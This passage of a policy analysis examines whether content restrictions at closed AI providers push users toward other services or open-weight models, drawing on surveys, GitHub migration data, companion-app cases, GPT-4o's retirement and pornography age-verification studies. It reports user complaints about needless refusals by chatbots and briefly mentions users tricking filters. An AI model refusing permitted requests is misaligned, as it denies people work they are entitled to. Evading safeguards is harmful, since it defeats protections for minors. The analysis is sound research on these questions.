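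For sexual content, the most serious omission from usage logs is use on home computers. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so OpenRouter misses a meaningful part of small-model use. Many altered models are also small. If people start running these models at home because closed providers refuse their requests, no platform's logs will record that use.

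## Surveys and case studies of switching

Surveys can reach people who use only a chatbot's own app and ask them why they chose it, but the answers depend heavily on who responds.

### What users say

For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed users of AI assistants in late 2025, mostly through Reddit technology groups and professional networks. They received 388 responses in two waves and took most of their figures from the 237 in the second. Two-thirds of those 237 had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and 24.5% had used DeepSeek. Among the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants and 52.9% at least three.

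These people were not typical users. About 80% used AI daily or almost daily, and about two-thirds were developers, data specialists, researchers or students. The DeepSeek figure is also weak evidence about people who run models themselves. Of the 41 DeepSeek users who described their plan, 38 had a free one, which suggests they used the company's own service, with its filters.

Figures for ordinary consumers are very different. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reports that for most of that year fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider. Only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. Both authors work at the investor a16z, which has no obvious reason to understate how many people use more than one provider.

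Part of the gap comes from the length of time each figure covers. If every ChatGPT user had an independent 10% chance of visiting a rival in any week, 94% would do so at least once in six months:

1 − 0.9^26 ≈ 0.94

The same people probably visit rivals every week, so the true share would be much lower. Someone can also count as a user of two assistants while doing nearly everything with one. Moore and Moore's figure covers only the big providers, so it would miss a person who used ChatGPT for work and a small companion app for erotica.

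Awan and colleagues also asked whether people had changed their main assistant. Of 45 Claude users, 14 had switched from another assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. Of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini, 18 came from ChatGPT. Most people start with ChatGPT, and 72% of its current users said it was their first AI assistant, so these figures don't show unusual dissatisfaction with it.

The reasons people gave offer limited support for the idea that filters drive them to open-weight models. Respondents rated nine reasons for adopting each assistant on a five-point scale. Content policy was the highest-rated reason only for Grok, averaging 3.69 among 26 people. DeepSeek's users gave their highest rating, 4.02, to recommendations from others. Some people do choose an assistant for its looser rules, but they can find one at another closed provider.

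When Awan and colleagues asked for the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots, 26 of 170 people (15.3%) described censorship or needless refusals, mostly by ChatGPT and Claude. Only made-up answers drew more complaints (22.4%). The researchers sorted these answers without an independent check and did not report how many of the 26 had left a provider over a refusal.

The survey's closest measure of displacement is a question about price. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, about 14 said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%, and about 10 said they would stop using AI tools. So 58% of those who expected to leave expected to switch to a competitor. But people often predict their own behaviour badly, and they may react differently to refusals, because a price rise affects every use of ChatGPT and a refusal affects only one kind of request.

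### What companies do when a model disappears

Business surveys mostly ask which suppliers a company uses. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders. According to Awan and colleagues' summary, the survey found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the business market and that most organisations used several models. Those models could all be closed, as when a company uses both GPT and Claude, so this finding doesn't show how many organisations would turn to open weights. The records that House investigators collected from Airbnb and DoorDash are more informative on that point, but they cover very few companies.

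The evidence is better on what developers do when a closed provider forces them to change. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved an application off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. Of 3,933 changes involving models that had already shut down, 2,236 named a replacement. Between 68% and 74% stayed with the company that had retired their model, 16% added a second provider, and only 8% moved to a different one.

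The share that changed provider was 7% whether or not the developer reported that the application had broken. Many of the changes Kim collected were routine updates or unrelated edits, but the share was similar, at 8%, among the 112 changes that two human coders had confirmed as genuine and that said what the developer had switched to.

This is probably a low estimate of what would happen after a content ban. A retired model usually has a successor that does the same work, and the median change in Kim's data added only 14 lines of code. If a provider bans erotica, its next model will probably refuse it too, so staying doesn't solve the customer's problem. But Kim's data covers programmers, who can change providers more easily than someone who only knows the ChatGPT app. Kim also could not count projects whose owners gave up or switched without mentioning the old model, and does not report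 how many of the replacements were open-weight.

### Services built for refused users

AI Dungeon is the earliest well-known case of a content rule helping to create a rival. In April 2021, the maker of this text-adventure game, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, began filtering sexual content involving children. The filter also blocked innocent stories, and some players left for NovelAI, a new service built on open-weight models. This is evidence that users will switch, but not of how many did.

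The same thing happened on a larger scale after Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, opened in September 2022 and soon restricted sexual chats. Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) interviewed 18 developers and founders in the uncensored AI business for *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*. The founder of one rival, Chub AI, said Character.AI's restrictions had spurred him to build it. Chub launched its own chat service in July 2023 on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and its home page addressed people whom OpenAI had banned. Founders of at least seven other services said they used or had used Meta's models.

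Open weights made these companies easier to start. Some earlier services had run on OpenAI's models and had to keep finding ways around its controls. No provider could cut off a service built on Llama.

Chub's founder put its income at more than $1 million a year, with prices starting at $5 a month. That amounts to about 17,000 subscribers, or fewer if some paid more. Character.AI reported around 3.5 million daily visitors in 2024, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Chub's subscribers would equal only about half a percent of that audience, and some of them may never have used Character.AI.

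Weiss and Sternlicht found that the most popular scenarios on Chub were sexual role-play involving children, and Chub's founder said he did not moderate what users submitted. Some of the people who moved there wanted material that a closed provider has to refuse even if they can get it elsewhere, so their switching is not an argument for looser rules.

Civitai's restrictions provide less evidence about whether users leave closed models for open ones. In May 2025 the site, where people share open-weight image models, banned content depicting real people. Its users were already working with open weights, so those who left were moving from one source of open models to another.

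### Replika and Character.AI's younger users

In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play under regulatory pressure. Users could still talk to their companions but lost a form of intimacy they were used to. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. The announcement came after legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

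Do and colleagues list both among 30 occasions since 2023 when a company changed or shut down an AI companion. For 19 of these, they collected 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit groups devoted to the platforms, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They compared these with posts in three unaffected groups, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of these effects were larger when a company removed or severely restricted what had sustained the relationship.

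The displacement inequality counts no harm for people who give up after a refusal. These results suggest this is wrong for some companion users, because losing an established relationship can itself cause distress. This omission matters less for someone whom ChatGPT has always refused, since that person has lost nothing. Reddit posts are also an imperfect measure of distress because upset users have more reason to post, and two weeks is too short to tell whether they recovered.

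The study doesn't follow people to their next service, which would be hard to do with this method. Someone who leaves Replika for another app will probably stop posting in Replika's group, so the people who switch are the most likely to disappear from the data.

Earlier research on Soulmate, a companion app that closed completely, is more directly about switching. Do and colleagues say the study asked 58 users about the closure, and that many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Because these users could not stay, their behaviour is better evidence of how people respond to a shutdown than of how they respond to a ban on one kind of conversation.

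Some teenagers have described leaving Character.AI before the 2025 ban. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that the most common reason for wanting to cut back was a growing sense that the app was harming their lives. Others lost interest once they had more company in real life, and some were frustrated by its censorship. Character.AI's rules had therefore driven away some minors, but not everyone who left was necessarily looking for a less restricted chatbot.

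### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it for paying customers after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the company meant 0.1% of its roughly 800 million weekly users. The share was bound to be small because most people use the free version and could not choose GPT-4o.

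GPT-4o's retirement shows how attached users respond when a closed provider takes something away, though it was not a change in content rules. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. Some of these were about reaching GPT-4o by other routes, such as OpenAI's API, so the share about leaving OpenAI was even smaller.

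Another 976 posts, or 1.7%, called for a lasting way to keep the model, such as preserving old versions or publishing the weights. These users wanted open weights to keep a model whose behaviour they already liked, rather than to avoid refusals, so an existing open-weight model would not have met their need. More than a quarter of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said that nothing else was an adequate replacement.

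The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes another study of the same movement, in which only a few users considered moving to a competitor such as Gemini. Many felt that their companion could not exist outside OpenAI's service. One said, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Some participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a small study of people with AI companions, had however learned to "port" a companion to another platform by treating it as a collection of traits. One participant's companion had talked to Claude and another's to Grok, both closed models.

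The 2.3% is limited evidence because the hashtag attracted people who wanted to stay, and anyone who had happily moved to another model had little reason to keep using the hashtag. The percentages also count posts rather than people, and the 6,270 accounts averaged about ten posts each. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and had not yet checked how reliably it identified their main subject.

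These cases suggest that what users lose affects where they go. Someone who wants an explicit story can get one from any capable model that will write it, but someone who has spent a year with a particular companion may prefer a restricted version of it to a new one without restrictions. A single displacement rate for "refused users" would not show this difference.

### Age checks on pornography sites

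Research on pornography sites comes much closer to measuring displacement. In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring these sites to verify that their visitors were adults, and 24 other states later passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors from most of those states. Its biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and remained available.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to study the effects of state age-verification laws. To estimate what would have happened in a state without its law, the researchers used a synthetic control, which combines data from states without such laws to resemble the state being studied. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the main site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for virtual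 private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, had risen by 23.6%.

The two percentages don't show that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second, because they have different bases and searches don't measure time spent on a site. Searches can exaggerate a shift, since someone who already uses a site may go straight to it, while a newcomer has to look it up.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoided these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software, which recorded visits even when someone used a VPN. The researchers compared people in states where Pornhub had closed with people in states where it was still available, from 16 weeks before the closure to eight weeks after. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the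 25 most popular sites.

| Hours | What happened after the restrictions |
|---|---|
| 50 | Were already on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there |
| 30 | Continued on the restricted sites, mainly through VPNs |
| 10 | Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws |
| 10 | Stopped |

After the change, sites that ignored the laws had 60 of the remaining 90 hours, or two-thirds. That share alone would greatly overstate displacement, because those sites already had 50 of the 60 hours before the change. Similarly, if people already used another chatbot for erotica, their earlier use of it isn't displacement.

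Time spent on sites that ignored the laws rose by about 21%, compared with the 48.1% rise in searches. The two studies covered different sites and periods, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap supports the suspicion that search data overstate how much people moved to these sites.

The restrictions affected 50 of the 100 hours. Of these, 60% continued through workarounds, 20% moved to other services and 20% stopped. The displacement share is 20% of all affected use, or 50% if workarounds are left out. The choice between these shares can reverse a conclusion about policy. In the earlier displacement example, each use causes 1 unit of harm on the original service and 3 elsewhere, and allowing the content causes 1,250 units in total.

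| Response to a refusal | Harm if the provider refuses | Harm if it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 600 use a workaround, 200 move, 200 stop | 600 + (200 × 3) = 1,200 | 1,250 |
| No workarounds: 500 move, 500 stop | 500 × 3 = 1,500 | 1,250 |

If users have workarounds, refusing is slightly less harmful, and if they don't, it is clearly worse. For a chatbot, the equivalent of using a VPN would be tricking the filters or giving a false age. The displacement inequality doesn't account for such workarounds.

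Brown and colleagues found no noticeable movement to obscure sites outside the top 25. If AI users behave similarly, most who leave a closed provider will go to well-known services, and few will install an altered model at home, which takes more effort than visiting an obscure site.

But the two markets differ in important ways. Pornhub blocked everyone in a state, while a content rule blocks only some requests on a service that people also use for work or homework. A ChatGPT user who is refused erotica therefore has more reason to keep the account and use another service only for that. Pornography sites also offer similar videos, but an AI companion's memory and personality may not transfer to another service. And before the laws, the sites that would ignore them already accounted for half the time people spent on the leading pornography sites, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for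 AI erotica.

The panel did not record private browsing, which many people use for pornography, and 87% of its devices were desktop computers. It included only adults, although the laws were meant to protect children. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, but households with children showed a larger drop than those without. Brown and colleagues conclude that the effect on minors remains unclear.

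### How to measure displacement

A study of AI could use much the same design if a provider changed its content rules on a known date, but not for everyone at once. AI providers usually change their rules for all users together, which leaves no comparison group. But they could introduce a change country by country, or for a randomly chosen group of adults first. If OpenAI ever launches its adult mode, a staged launch would be a good opportunity for such a study. Companies already run experiments of this kind. Do and colleagues mention that the companion app Chai tested limiting how much users could see of their old conversations.

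Researchers would then have to follow the same people across providers. Volunteers could install software that records how long they spend on ChatGPT, companion apps, sites that host open-weight models, and programs such as Ollama that run models at home. To protect privacy, the software could classify conversations on the volunteer's device and report only the minutes spent in each category. The study should cover people who had asked for the affected content before the change, since a new rule on erotica makes no difference to people who only use AI for other things.

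Researchers would then calculate the diversion ratio for each destination, which is the share of the restricted provider's lost use that moved there. The comparison group shows how much of each change the rule caused. In this invented example, a provider bans erotica for one group but not the other. The figures are average minutes of erotic chat per person per week, and the last column is the first group's change minus the second's.

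| Where people chat | Banned group, before → after | Comparison group, before → after | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider with the ban | 20 → 8 | 20 → 22 | −14 |
| Other closed services | 10 → 14 | 10 → 11 | +3 |
| Hosted open-weight models | 6 → 11 | 6 → 8 | +3 |
| Self-run models | 2 → 4 | 2 → 3 | +1 |
| Total | 38 → 37 | 38 → 44 | −7 |

The ban reduced use of the provider by 14 minutes per person. Seven of those minutes moved elsewhere, a displacement share of 50%, and four of the seven went to open-weight models. Without the comparison group, the provider would seem to have lost 12 minutes and the alternatives to have gained 11, which would suggest that 92% of the lost use moved. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from growth in the alternatives that would have happened anyway.

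Use of self-run models would be the hardest part to measure. If a panel had 550,000 members, as Brown and colleagues' did, and 1% of them had asked the provider for erotica, there would be 5,500 people to study, or 2,750 in each group. If the ban led 2% of the affected group to run a model at home, the estimate would be based on only 55 people. Researchers would probably need to recruit extra volunteers who already write erotica with chatbots, then adjust the results to reflect how common such people are.

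The study should also last longer than eight weeks, because it takes time to find and set up another model, and some people who leave will come back, as DeepSeek's users on OpenRouter seem to have done. Volunteers could answer questions about loneliness, compulsive use and wellbeing at the start and the end, since a displacement share doesn't measure whether people were better or worse off after switching. Minors would need a separate study with their parents' consent. Teenagers willing to tell researchers and parents about their chatbot use are unlikely to be typical, so even a careful study would be least reliable for the group that age checks are meant to protect.
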